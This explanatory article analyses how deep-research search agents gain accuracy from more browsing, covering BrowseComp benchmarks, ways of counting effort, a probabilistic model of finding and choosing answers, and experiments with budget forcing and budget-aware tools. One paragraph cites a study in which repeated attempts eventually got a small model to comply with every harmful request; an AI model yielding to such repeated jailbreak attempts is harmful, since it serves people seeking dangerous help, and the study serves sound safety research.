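# Accuracy gains from more browsing effort in deep-research agents

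## What deep-research agents do and how their effort is measured

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps before it answers a question. It writes a search query, reads the results, reasons in text about what is still missing, and then either searches again or answers. OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples, and several open-source versions exist. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) traces the idea to WebGPT, a 2021 system that let a language model search Bing and cite the results. On hard questions these agents tend to answer better when they search more, but the size of the gain depends a good deal on how one measures search effort and answer quality.

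### One question through the loop

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, illustrate the task with a question about a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series featured in a world-famous record book and in an Australian photographer's publication, the third inspired a legacy sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Searching for any one of these clues is not much help, because hundreds of games came out in 1992 and plenty hold a record of some kind. Only the combination identifies the game, and probably no web page lists all the clues together.

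The agent that Zeng and colleagues built follows ReAct, a common pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. At each step it can either call a search tool or give its final answer. A run on the video game question might go as follows (the details are invented, the mechanism is theirs):

1. The model reads the question along with an instruction that sets the maximum number of searches. It reasons that the Chinese dub is the rarest clue and worth trying first.
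2. It calls the search tool with a query about series whose fifth game introduced Chinese voice acting, and adds a short statement of what the search is for.
3. The tool runs the search. A helper model inside the tool reads the results, opens further pages if the results are too thin, and returns organised notes.
4. The notes join the text that the agent works from. Suppose they name four series. The agent now has candidates, and it searches for the first game of each one together with the record book.
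5. Two series fail, one passes and one remains unclear. The agent either searches again or settles on the series that passed, looks up which of its games dates from 1992, and answers.

Unless a run reaches the maximum, only the model determines when it ends. An agent may well stop at step 5 without having checked the photographer or the legacy sequel.

Allabadi and colleagues tested Open Deep Research, an open-source system without such a loop. It writes one query, opens the top result and answers from that page. It got none of 60 test questions right. The team then built a version that splits the question into sub-questions and keeps searching until the evidence looks sufficient or time runs out. This version got six questions right (10%), but the team also changed the output format, so the gain can't be attributed to the looping alone. Two commercial systems, one from Anthropic and one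 from Google, scored zero on the same 60 questions, which suggests the questions were hard.

### Three benchmarks

Those 60 questions come from BrowseComp, the benchmark used to gather much of the evidence on search effort. Researchers at OpenAI released it in 2025 with 1,266 questions on entertainment, science, history, politics, geography and other topics. According to Allabadi and colleagues, each question writer started with a person, place or thing, chose a set of properties that together fit nothing else, and asked for whatever has them all. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. The answers are short, and checking one usually takes far less searching than finding it.

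The writers also screened each question for difficulty, making sure that another person could not answer it within ten minutes and that ChatGPT (with and without browsing) and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research all failed on it. Similar systems therefore had low early scores partly because the benchmark only included questions that the systems of early 2025 got wrong.

BrowseComp-ZH applies the same idea to the Chinese web, with 289 questions. BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of the original questions but replaces the open web with a fixed collection of documents, because live search results change. Allabadi and colleagues got a different ranking of pages each time they submitted the same query. With a fixed collection, researchers can change one part of the system and keep the rest the same. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *BrowseComp-Plus* with the retriever, the component that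 picks out documents for a query. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, an old keyword-matching method, and 70.1% with a newer retriever that matches by meaning. It gained those 14 points while making fewer searches, so the number of searches is at best a rough guide to how much an agent has found out.

Running all 1,266 BrowseComp questions is expensive, so academic groups often use a sample. Zeng and colleagues drew 100 questions at random. At 20% accuracy, a sample of 100 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$, or four percentage points, compared with about one point for the full set. Differences of two or three points in the smaller experiments are therefore weak evidence.

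### Counting effort

Researchers usually measure browsing effort in tool calls, which are single requests by the agent to an outside tool, but different groups define a call differently. In Zeng and colleagues' agent, one call covers a search plus whatever pages the helper model opens. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give their agent one tool that returns a list of search results with snippets and another that fetches the full text of a page, and they count the two separately. On BrowseComp, the open model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls per question in Zeng and colleagues' set-up, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches and 1.4 page openings in Liu and colleagues'. Because the two groups count calls differently, these figures don't show that GLM-4.5 read five times as much.

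Even within one set-up, the same number of calls can return different amounts of information. Zeng and colleagues replaced the helper model inside their search tool with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, without changing the agent. The agent made about as many calls as before, but its accuracy fell from 19% to 12%.

Parallel requests also complicate the count. Some of the tool-use charts in OpenAI's March 2026 product announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, show "tool yields", the number of times a model pauses to wait for its tools. Two batches of three parallel requests count as six calls but only two yields. Yields therefore measure waiting time better than calls do, but they are a worse measure of how much material came in.

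Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, in which a model reads and writes. They can grow much faster than calls, because the model works from the whole run so far at every step. Suppose each step adds $m$ tokens. Over $n$ steps the model then processes

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. That is $55m$ for ten steps and $210m$ for twenty, so doubling the calls nearly quadruples the tokens. Model providers charge a lower rate for text that the model has already processed once, and the bill therefore climbs less steeply than the token count.

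Money puts the different kinds of effort on one scale. Liu and colleagues define the cost of answering a question $x$ as

$$C(x) = c_{\text{token}}(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)\,P_i$$

where $c_{\text{token}}(x)$ is the price of all the tokens, $c_i(x)$ is the number of calls the agent made to tool $i$, and $P_i$ is the price of one such call. The weakness of this measure is that prices change, so a cost from 2025 says little about the same run a year later.

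Liu and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp show how far these measures can diverge, and how a budget, the most effort a run may use, differs from the effort it does use. The budget applies to each tool separately, and the other figures are averages per question.

| Calls allowed per tool | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost (US cents) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 | 10.3% |
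| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 | 12.6% |

Raising the budget from 10 to 30 increased searches by 75% and cost by 54%, and accuracy hardly moved. Raising it from 30 to 100 increased searches by only 3%, yet cost went up by 24% and accuracy by two points. My best reading would be wrong to lean on the accuracy figures, since

 the 12.6% is an average over three repetitions with a spread of ±1.2 points. The cost is more telling. A few very long runs probably account for the extra money, because their tokens grow faster than their calls.

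With 100 calls allowed, the average run made about 14 searches, so the budget didn't constrain the agent on most questions. The experimenter sets the budget, but how much of it gets used depends on the model and the question. Plotting accuracy against the budget therefore makes the last two points of accuracy seem to take 70 extra calls, when the average run made only half a search more.

### One long run or several short ones

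Researchers can make an agent search more in two ways. Sequential scaling extends a single run, either with a larger budget or through budget forcing, which means telling an agent that proposes an answer to keep searching. Parallel scaling uses several independent runs on the same question and combines their answers. A hundred calls could be one run of 100 or five runs of 20. The long run can build on everything it has read so far, but it also carries every false lead forward. The short runs each start fresh but repeat a lot of each other's work.

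Accuracy can be measured over one run per question or several. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the share of questions that a single run gets right. Pass@K is the share for which at least one of K runs gives the right answer, and Maj@K is the share for which the most common answer among the K runs is right. Suppose eight runs on the video game question return the right game twice, one wrong game three times, and three other wrong games once each. The question counts as correct under Pass@8 but not under Maj@8, because the most common answer is wrong.

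Pass@K rises almost automatically with K. If each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K runs is right is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.1$ and eight runs, this is 57%. A user who doesn't know the answer can't get that accuracy without a way to pick the right answer out of the eight. Pass@K is therefore best read as the highest accuracy that choosing among the runs could achieve, whereas Maj@K is an accuracy that a working system could deliver.

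Developers can use the same right-or-wrong check in training. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the number of searches. For example, it can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### BrowseComp scores since 2025

OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp in 2025, according to Zeng and colleagues' comparison. Allabadi and colleagues note that most systems in the benchmark's first round of tests scored below 10%, and that the one that scored about 50% used a lot of test-time compute (computation spent while answering). The open models that Zeng and colleagues ran in their own simple agent scored 8% (Qwen3-2507), 11% (K2) and 19% (GLM-4.5) without budget forcing or parallel runs.

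By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 65.8% for GPT-5.2, 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 89.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, the version it sells for the hardest tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the new model, compared with 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps of about a point at this level could easily be due to chance.

The Steel.dev leaderboard lists a higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.2%, and labels Astra's 91.5% a single-agent score. The difference between the two figures for Sol may come from parallel scaling, since OpenAI offers an "ultra" setting for that model that coordinates several agents at once.

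More searching explains only some of the rise since 2025. OpenAI warns that its scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also reflect changes in its search system and in the web between the two tests. It also blocked a longer list of websites for GPT-5.4, to keep the agent away from pages that contain the benchmark's answers. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, from April 2026, points out that Anthropic reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6, more than Google's comparison showed for the same model. Anthropic had turned the model's reasoning off because it scored better that way, while Google had run it at high reasoning intensity. OpenAI's figures for Astra are the maximum at any effort setting, so they don't show how much searching the 91.5% took.

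## How extra searches turn into right answers

An agent needs two things to get a question right. The right candidate has to turn up somewhere in the material it reads, and the agent has to pick that candidate over the others. A run on the video game question could fail because the right series never appears in any search result, or because it does appear and the agent settles on another series that fits most of the clues. Accuracy after $n$ searches is therefore a product:

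$$A(n) = F(n) \times C(n)$$

Here $F(n)$ is the share of questions for which the answer has turned up within $n$ searches, and $C(n)$ is the share of those questions that the agent then answers correctly. The formula is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any agent that almost never answers correctly without first finding the answer.

An agent could answer correctly without finding the evidence, by guessing or by remembering the answer from training. Liu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. They ran six open-weight agents on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same tools and retriever, and used human annotations of which documents are enough to derive each answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved at least one of these documents and others did not. Agents were right 73.8% of the time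 when they retrieved one and 2.2% of the time when they didn't, so correct answers from guessing or memory are rare enough to ignore here.

Their error counts also give rough values for the two factors. Kimi K2.6 answered 69% of the questions correctly. It retrieved a decisive document but still failed on another 16%, and never retrieved one on the remaining 15%. So the answer appeared in its search results for about 85% of questions, and it answered about 81% of those correctly, which gives $0.85 \times 0.81 \approx 0.69$. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the two factors are 73% and 72%, for an accuracy of 52%. In five of the six agents, most errors came from never finding a decisive document.

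The two factors can also change separately. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares two trained agents on 1,200 synthetic questions, one of which had received credit during training for queries that retrieved the required passages. That agent found none of the passages on 551 questions and all of them on 167, compared with 616 and 142 for the other agent. But at any given share of passages found, its answers weren't consistently better than the other agent's. This comparison is rough because the agents reached each share on different sets of questions, but the results look like a gain in $F$ with little change in $C$.

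### Finding the answer

In the simplest model of the first step, each search has the same chance $p$ of turning up the answer, independently of the others. The Pass@K formula then applies, with searches in place of runs:

$$F(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, ten searches find the answer about 10% of the time, 100 searches 63% of the time, and 1,000 searches almost always.

The formula assumes that one search has no effect on the next, but an agent writes each query after reading the earlier results, which can make later searches better than the formula predicts. Suppose there are 100 candidates and each search checks one. An agent that picks at random and may repeat itself has a 63% chance of checking the right one within 100 searches, while an agent that remembers what it has ruled out is certain to. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses searching without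 repeats as its baseline, where checking $T$ of $N$ candidates succeeds with probability $T/N$. Earlier results can also raise $p$ directly. For example, once the agent knows the name of a game series, it can put the name in the query.

Earlier results can also lead every later search astray. One of Liu and Zhu's questions asks for the bird of a US state, with clues about the height of its capitol building, its population growth, its governor's marriage and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 decided the border clue allowed a foreign answer, settled on Uttarakhand in India and explained away the clues that didn't fit. It answered "Himalayan monal" after 38 searches, which were closer to one attempt than to 38 independent ones. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states one at a time and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches.

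A small change to the model captures this. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that looks through records for a missing detail and can ask a person instead. The detail is in the records with probability $r$, and if it is there, each search finds it with chance $p$. After $k$ failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{r\,p\,(1-p)^k}{1-r+r(1-p)^k}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $p = 0.1$, the chance that the next search succeeds starts at 8% and drops to 5.8% after ten failures and 0.6% after forty. However long the agent continues, it can't succeed more than 80% of the time. In the paper, $r$ is the chance that the detail exists in the records, but it could equally be read as the chance that a run starts from a workable interpretation of the question. A run that starts from a bad interpretation may never recover, but a new run might start from a better one.

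Literal repetition seems to be a smaller problem than bad interpretations. Liu and Zhu found that near-identical consecutive queries made up 5.0% of the weakest agent's moves and at most 1.5% for each of the other five. Yet in 55–67% of the failed runs that never retrieved a decisive document, the agent hadn't reached any relevant document. Some of those questions may be very hard. But all six agents used the same retriever, so the 366 questions on which they disagreed show that failure to find the answer often depends on how the agent searches.

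Separate runs fit the independence assumption better than searches within a single run, where each search builds on the last. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use this formula to model repeated attempts at maths problems and other tasks, and explicitly exclude methods in which one attempt builds on another.

### Why the average curve looks smooth

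Researchers often plot accuracy against effort, with effort on a logarithmic axis. *DeepDive* (2025), for example, plots accuracy against the maximum number of tool calls on such an axis. A nearly straight line means that each tenfold increase in effort raises accuracy by about the same number of points. In the simple model, a mixture of questions can produce this pattern, although no single question does.

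Suppose a benchmark has three equal groups of questions, where $p$ is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table shows the chance that the answer has turned up.

| Searches | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.001$ | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Going from 10 to 100 searches adds 32 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 30. For small $p$, the formula is close to $1-e^{-pn}$, which depends only on the product $pn$, so a question with a tenth of the chance needs about ten times as many searches to reach the same accuracy. On the logarithmic axis, each group's curve is S-shaped and climbs from 10% to 90% over roughly a 22-fold increase in searches. The easy group levels off just as the middle group is climbing fastest, and the hard group climbs after that. Each tenfold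 increase therefore adds about one group's worth of correct answers, or a third of the benchmark.

The same thing happens without distinct groups. If the values of $p$ spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $a$ to $b$, the slope of the average curve is approximately

$$\frac{dF}{d\ln n} = \frac{e^{-an}-e^{-bn}}{\ln(b/a)}$$

When $n$ is much larger than $1/b$ and much smaller than $1/a$, the numerator is close to 1 and the slope is constant. The curve bends only at the two ends, where $n$ is too small to solve even the easiest questions or large enough to solve the hardest. If every question had $p=0.01$, the average would instead rise from about 10% to 63% to nearly 100% as $n$ went from 10 to 100 to 1,000. A straight line on a published plot may therefore reflect the mix of questions in the benchmark as much as anything about the agent.

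Good evidence for this averaging effect also comes from outside web search. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated independent attempts at 128 maths problems and at 159 harmful requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. For each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems improved much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny chances of success. The exception was a small model, Llama 3 8B, which attackers eventually got to comply with every request. It had no tail of very hard requests, so its average rose faster. The slow curves in that paper are power laws rather than straight lines against the logarithm of effort, but in both cases the spread of difficulty determines the shape.

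A mixture of easy and hard questions also makes searching look less and less productive, even if the agent never gets worse at it. In the three-group example, the chance that the next search succeeds on a question still unsolved falls from 3.7% at the start to 2.0% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100, because the easy questions tend to be solved first. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) reports that each further tool call brought in fewer new facts for GPT-5 and two other agents, and Liu and Zhu found that most runs that retrieve a decisive document do so early. Both patterns could come from mixed difficulty, from runs stuck on a bad interpretation, or from queries that get worse, and a falling yield alone isn't enough to tell which.

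The results in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) loosely fit the mixed-difficulty account. Raising an agent's step limit from 50 to 300 did not noticeably increase the median length of its successful runs, while most failed runs reached the limit. In the three-group example, the same increase in the limit would raise the median successful run from 10 searches to 22, so the example only partly reproduces the flat median.

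### Choosing it once found

More searching can also make the second step harder. Suppose $C$ is 90% after ten searches and loses a quarter of its value with every tenfold increase, because the agent has to sort through more wrong candidates and more text. Combining this with the three-group example gives:

| Searches | Answer has turned up | Agent picks it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 90% | 23% |
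| 100 | 58% | 68% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 51% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 38% | 38% |

Accuracy peaks and then falls, although choosing gets worse at a steady rate. Each tenfold increase shrinks $C$ to three quarters of its previous value, so $F$ has to grow by a factor of at least 1.33 to make up for it. $F$ grows by a factor of 2.3 in the first tenfold increase and 1.5 in the second, but only 1.14 in the third, because few answers remain to be found. These numbers are illustrative. They show that a peak can occur, but can't be used to predict where a real agent's accuracy would peak.

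More searching could lower $C$ if the agent loses what it found. In *DetouR* (2026), the chance that an answering model sees all the passages it needs is the chance of retrieving them times the chance of keeping them in the final text. Long runs can also end before the agent gives an answer. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, 38% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs ended without one, nearly always because the accumulated text had exceeded the model's context window.

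Misleading material may also keep an agent from the right answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a wrong hint raised the share of answers naming the hinted candidate from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that adopted the hint, eight had the right page among their search results, but the agent opened it in only three. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the hint had retrieved the right page. A wrong candidate can therefore interfere with either finding the right page or opening it, although a hint from an experimenter may well influence an agent more than a wrong candidate it finds itself.

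Extra text doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Liu and Zhu gave documents directly to GPT-4o, with no searching, it got 87.4% of questions right with only the decisive documents (about three per question) and 87.5% with all the relevant ones (about six). These documents were all useful, however, and a long browsing run also collects many useless ones. Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, cite several studies in which accuracy levelled off or fell as models received more retrieved documents, possibly because of the added noise.

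$C$ can also fall because it is an average over the questions for which the answer has turned up, and that set changes with $n$. After ten searches, the set consists mostly of easy questions. Harder ones join later, and if their answers are also harder to recognise, $C$ drops even though the agent handles each question as well as before.

$C$ can also rise when the agent uses its searches to check candidate answers. *DRNOISE* (2026) formally defines evidence as sufficient when the true facts seen so far leave exactly one possible answer. In the video game question, the second search may turn up the right series along with three others, and only further searches can eliminate those three. Picking the right answer from several candidates is also difficult across separate runs. For 16 runs of K2, Zeng and colleagues report a Pass@16 of about 34% but a Maj@16 of only around 12%.

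### What searching, reading and reasoning each buy

A new query mainly raises $F$ by widening the pool of candidates, while opening a page mainly raises $C$ by testing a candidate. The planning method that Liu and colleagues built for their budget experiments similarly separates exploration clues, which generate candidates, from verification clues, which test a property of an existing candidate. In the video game question, the Chinese dub might generate a short list of series, while the Australian photographer's publication is probably more useful as a test. Liu and colleagues warn against starting from a verification clue, because although it can lead straight to the answer, it can also use up the budget without narrowing the search.

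In practice, a search can also test a candidate, and an opened page can also supply new ones, for example by naming a related series. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, each search returned up to five extracts of as much as 512 tokens each, so an agent could often test a candidate without opening a page. The agents made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question and opened only one to three pages. Extracts made up 66–85% of the text the agents had accumulated by the end, and opened pages made up 2–16%.

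Reasoning between searches raises $p$ by improving the next query. A better search engine also raises $p$. Since $F$ depends on $pn$ when $p$ is small, doubling $p$ has the same effect on $F$ as doubling the number of searches, and it avoids the extra text. Among Liu and Zhu's agents, GLM 5.1 retrieved 79% of the decisive documents on average, with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b retrieved 52% with a median of 33. Both agents used the same retriever, so Liu and Zhu attribute the difference to the queries.

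It is less clear what good reasoning looks like. GLM tended to fix on one candidate and test it. This failed on the state bird question but worked on one that depended on identifying the author of a 2020 article, which GLM did within 37 searches. Kimi kept guessing at the final answer from new angles and still had not found the author after 90 searches. Over the whole benchmark, GLM correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi missed, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM missed.

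### Models fitted to real agents

The model above is an illustration, and I have fitted none of it to data.

The values of $p$ and $C$ are made up to show the mechanism. No published model seems to predict a deep-research agent's accuracy from its number of searches through both steps, though several come close.

Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to Gemini 3 Pro's results, but varied the number of targets instead of searches. The agent had to find the items on a list whose names produced given hash codes (scrambled strings that a search engine can't look up), so it had to go through the list item by item. It succeeded 43.0% of the time with one target, 32.6% with two and 22.1% with sixteen. If it found each target independently 43% of the time, it would find both of two targets about 18% of the time and all sixteen practically never. Wu and colleagues explain the 22% floor by a mixture of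 runs, some of which went through the whole list while others covered only part of it.

The paper's fitted curve decays towards that floor, and its largest error is at two targets, where it gives 37.4%. The fit is also inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. With the published decay rate of 0.73, the formula gives 30.2% for four targets, but the paper lists a prediction of 33.2%, so I would put little weight on the fit.

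Yue and colleagues studied a simpler system, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash broke a question into at most five rounds of sub-questions and retrieved documents for each. They fitted a model that predicts the system's performance from the number of documents, worked examples and rounds. With the best settings for each token budget, performance rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the tokens processed. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 12.2% at 16,000 tokens to 24.5% at 128,000 and 30.5% at a million, but was no higher at five million. *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025) proposes, explicitly as a hypothesis, a general law in which performance rises linearly with both reasoning and searching, based on these MuSiQue results and a set of maths results.

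Liu and Zhu fit a statistical model to 4,919 runs of search agents, comparing only agents that had answered the same question. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of decisive documents retrieved went with a 30-point higher chance of a right answer. Where agents disagreed, the ones that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average. An agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to keep looking, so this doesn't mean that searching less would have helped the others.

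## What happens when one run searches more

To test whether one more search would help, researchers have to change only how much an agent searches. Within a single run, they have raised the limit on calls, told the agent to continue after it proposes an answer, shown it how much of its budget remains, and cleared old text from its context so it can run longer.

### Raising the limit

Zeng and colleagues stated a call limit in the agent's instructions and stopped returning search results once the agent reached it. They tried limits of 15, 30 and 50 calls for Qwen3-2507 and K2, and went up to 100 for GLM-4.5. The agents often stopped well short of a high limit. When the limit for Qwen3-2507 rose from 15 to 50, the model made only slightly more calls, and its accuracy dropped at some settings.

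Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100. Liu and colleagues also recorded how often a search limit constrained the agent, and ran the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison.

| Model | Searches allowed | Searches made | Questions that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
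| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

Nearly all of Pro's gain from raising the search limit above 30 comes between 30 and 50, and it seems more likely to be chance variation between repetitions than an effect of extra searching. Only 9% of questions had reached the limit of 30, and the average number of searches rose by 0.18, or about two more for each of those questions. To explain the gain, Pro would have had to use those two searches to solve a fifth of the questions it had failed with 30.

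Flash is the better test of a higher limit, because the limit of 30 cut it off on 43% of questions. Raising the limit to 100 gave it about seven more searches per question on average, or roughly 17 more for each question that had hit the old limit. Accuracy rose by only one point, which is about one standard error on 1,266 questions.

Liu and colleagues attribute the ceiling to how these agents stop. An agent ends its run because it assesses its answer as good enough or because it is stuck. It has no information about how many calls remain, and it usually still has room in its context.

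Call limits matter much more in tasks where the agent runs out of calls. The same group tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. With 50 calls allowed, it used 46.0 on average and completed 36.8% of the repairs. With 70 allowed, it used 53.6 and completed 63.0%, a gain of 26 points for fewer than eight extra calls on average. A coding agent that runs out of calls halfway through a repair probably has nothing usable to submit, whereas a search agent can always guess, so part of that gain comes from letting the agent finish.

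In simulated customer-service conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.8% with a limit of 10 calls and 59.0% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit to 50 did not change the score further, because the agent needed fewer than seven calls on average.

### Telling the agent to keep searching

If agents stop before they need to, the obvious remedy is to refuse their first answer. Budget forcing works like this in Zeng and colleagues' version:

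1. The agent searches as usual and proposes an answer.
2. The controlling program adds more calls to the agent's allowance and tells it to explore other solution paths or search strategies.
3. The agent continues in the same context, with everything it has already read, and answers again.
4. The program repeats this for a set number of rounds.

The program gives the same instruction whether or not the answer was right, so the agent gets no hint. It could well abandon a correct answer.

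Each model started from the call limit at which it had done best. GLM-4.5 started at 50 calls and got 50 more in each of two rounds. The first round more than doubled its calls and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507 started at 15 calls and got 15 more in each of seven rounds, and its accuracy rose from 8% to 18%. Its accuracy peaked after the fifth round, while GLM-4.5 and K2 peaked after the first.

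The test had 100 questions, so GLM-4.5's gain is eight questions. If forcing corrected eight answers and spoiled none, chance would rarely produce that gain. The evidence would be much weaker if it corrected fourteen and spoiled six, and the published totals fit both cases. Picking the best of several rounds on the same 100 questions also makes the peak somewhat higher than it would be on new questions.

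The paper is less clear about what happens after the peak. According to its abstract, forcing soon degrades performance, but its results section describes gains that shrink as runs get longer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long runs make it hard for a model to reason coherently.

A little bookkeeping helps to show what must be changing. Suppose a round of forcing repairs a share $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Accuracy then goes from $a$ to

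$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)f$$

and it stops rising when $a = f/(f+s)$. If forcing spoils 10% of right answers, the first GLM-4.5 round must have repaired about 12% of wrong ones. At those rates, a second round would have taken accuracy to 33%, and further rounds would have pushed it towards 55%. In fact, the second round brought no improvement. For accuracy to stand still at 27% with the same spoilage, the repair rate has to drop below 4%.

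The 10% is an assumption, but any plausible figure leads to the same conclusion, that the second round repairs far fewer answers than the first or spoils far more. Both could be true, because the first round tends to solve the questions that a few more searches can solve, and by the second the agent is working from a much longer and messier context.

Forcing helped less reliably on other benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, GLM-4.5 did best with a limit of 30 calls and no forcing. On the simpler questions of xbench-DeepSearch, it did best with a limit of 15 calls. K2 did best without forcing on BrowseComp-ZH. Only Qwen3-2507 gained from forcing on all four benchmarks.

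Liu and colleagues similarly kept sending Gemini 2.5 Pro back to search until it had declined to use a tool five times in a row. Its accuracy improved and then levelled off.

All of these models date from 2025. Newer agents may gain less, because some already search for much longer unprompted. Rufus-Air, an open model that Amazon researchers released in 2026, averages 75 rounds of tool calls per BrowseComp question without forcing.

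### Showing the agent its budget

Forcing an agent to continue doesn't tell it how to use the extra calls. Liu and colleagues tried to address this with Budget Tracker, which adds a short note after every tool response listing how many searches and page openings the agent has used and how many remain. It also gives the agent rules at the start. With more than 70% of the budget left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages. As the budget shrinks, it should send fewer and narrower queries, and below 10% it should search only if absolutely necessary.

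With 100 calls allowed per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12.6% to 14.6% on BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.7% to 10.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 14.0%. The group also ran the three models on BrowseComp-ZH and on HLE-Search, a set of 200 Humanity's Last Exam questions that require search. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Any one of these gains could be noise, but it is unlikely that all nine are.

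The tracker helped most with efficiency. With only 10 calls allowed per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as the plain agent allowed 100. It made 8.5 searches instead of 14.2 and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. The plain agent scored 10.3% with the same 10-call limit. The agent with the tracker made only slightly more searches than that but opened nearly twice as many pages (1.09 against 0.60).

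The tracker gives agents advice on how to search along with the budget numbers, so the gain may not come from the numbers alone. Sending several varied queries at once, for example, could help an agent that didn't know its budget. An experiment with the advice but no numbers would separate the two effects.

The coding test gives better evidence for the numbers themselves. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of repairs Gemini 3 Flash Preview completed from 36.8% to 55.4%, although the agent made no more calls (45.7 with the tracker, 46.0 without). An agent that knows how many calls remain can save the last ones for finishing the repair.

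### A fuller system built around the budget

Liu and colleagues then built a larger system, BATS, which uses the remaining budget to decide what to do next. It works as follows:

1. The agent sorts the clues in the question into those that can generate candidates and those that can test them, and writes a branching checklist of steps.
2. It searches, marks each step as done, failed or partly done, and keeps failed steps on the list so that it doesn't repeat them.
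3. When it proposes an answer, a checking step goes through the question's conditions one by one and labels each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
4. If every condition holds, the system stores the answer. If a few remain unverified and there is budget left, the agent continues on the same path. If the path looks hopeless, it abandons it for another.
5. After storing an answer or abandoning a path, the system replaces the run so far with a short summary and makes a new attempt.
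6. When the budget for either tool runs out, another model picks the best of the stored answers.

Each entry below gives the accuracy of the plain agent followed by that of BATS, both with a budget of 100 calls per tool.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 24.6% | 31.5% → 46.0% | 20.5% → 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 14.3% | 26.5% → 34.3% | 14.7% → 19.5% |
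| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 41.5% | 20.5% → 29.0% |

Both agents had the same budget, but BATS used much more of it. On BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS averaged 87.3 searches and 13.6 opened pages per question, while the plain agent averaged 14.2 searches and 1.4 pages. BATS was roughly twice as accurate but cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times the plain agent's 10 cents.

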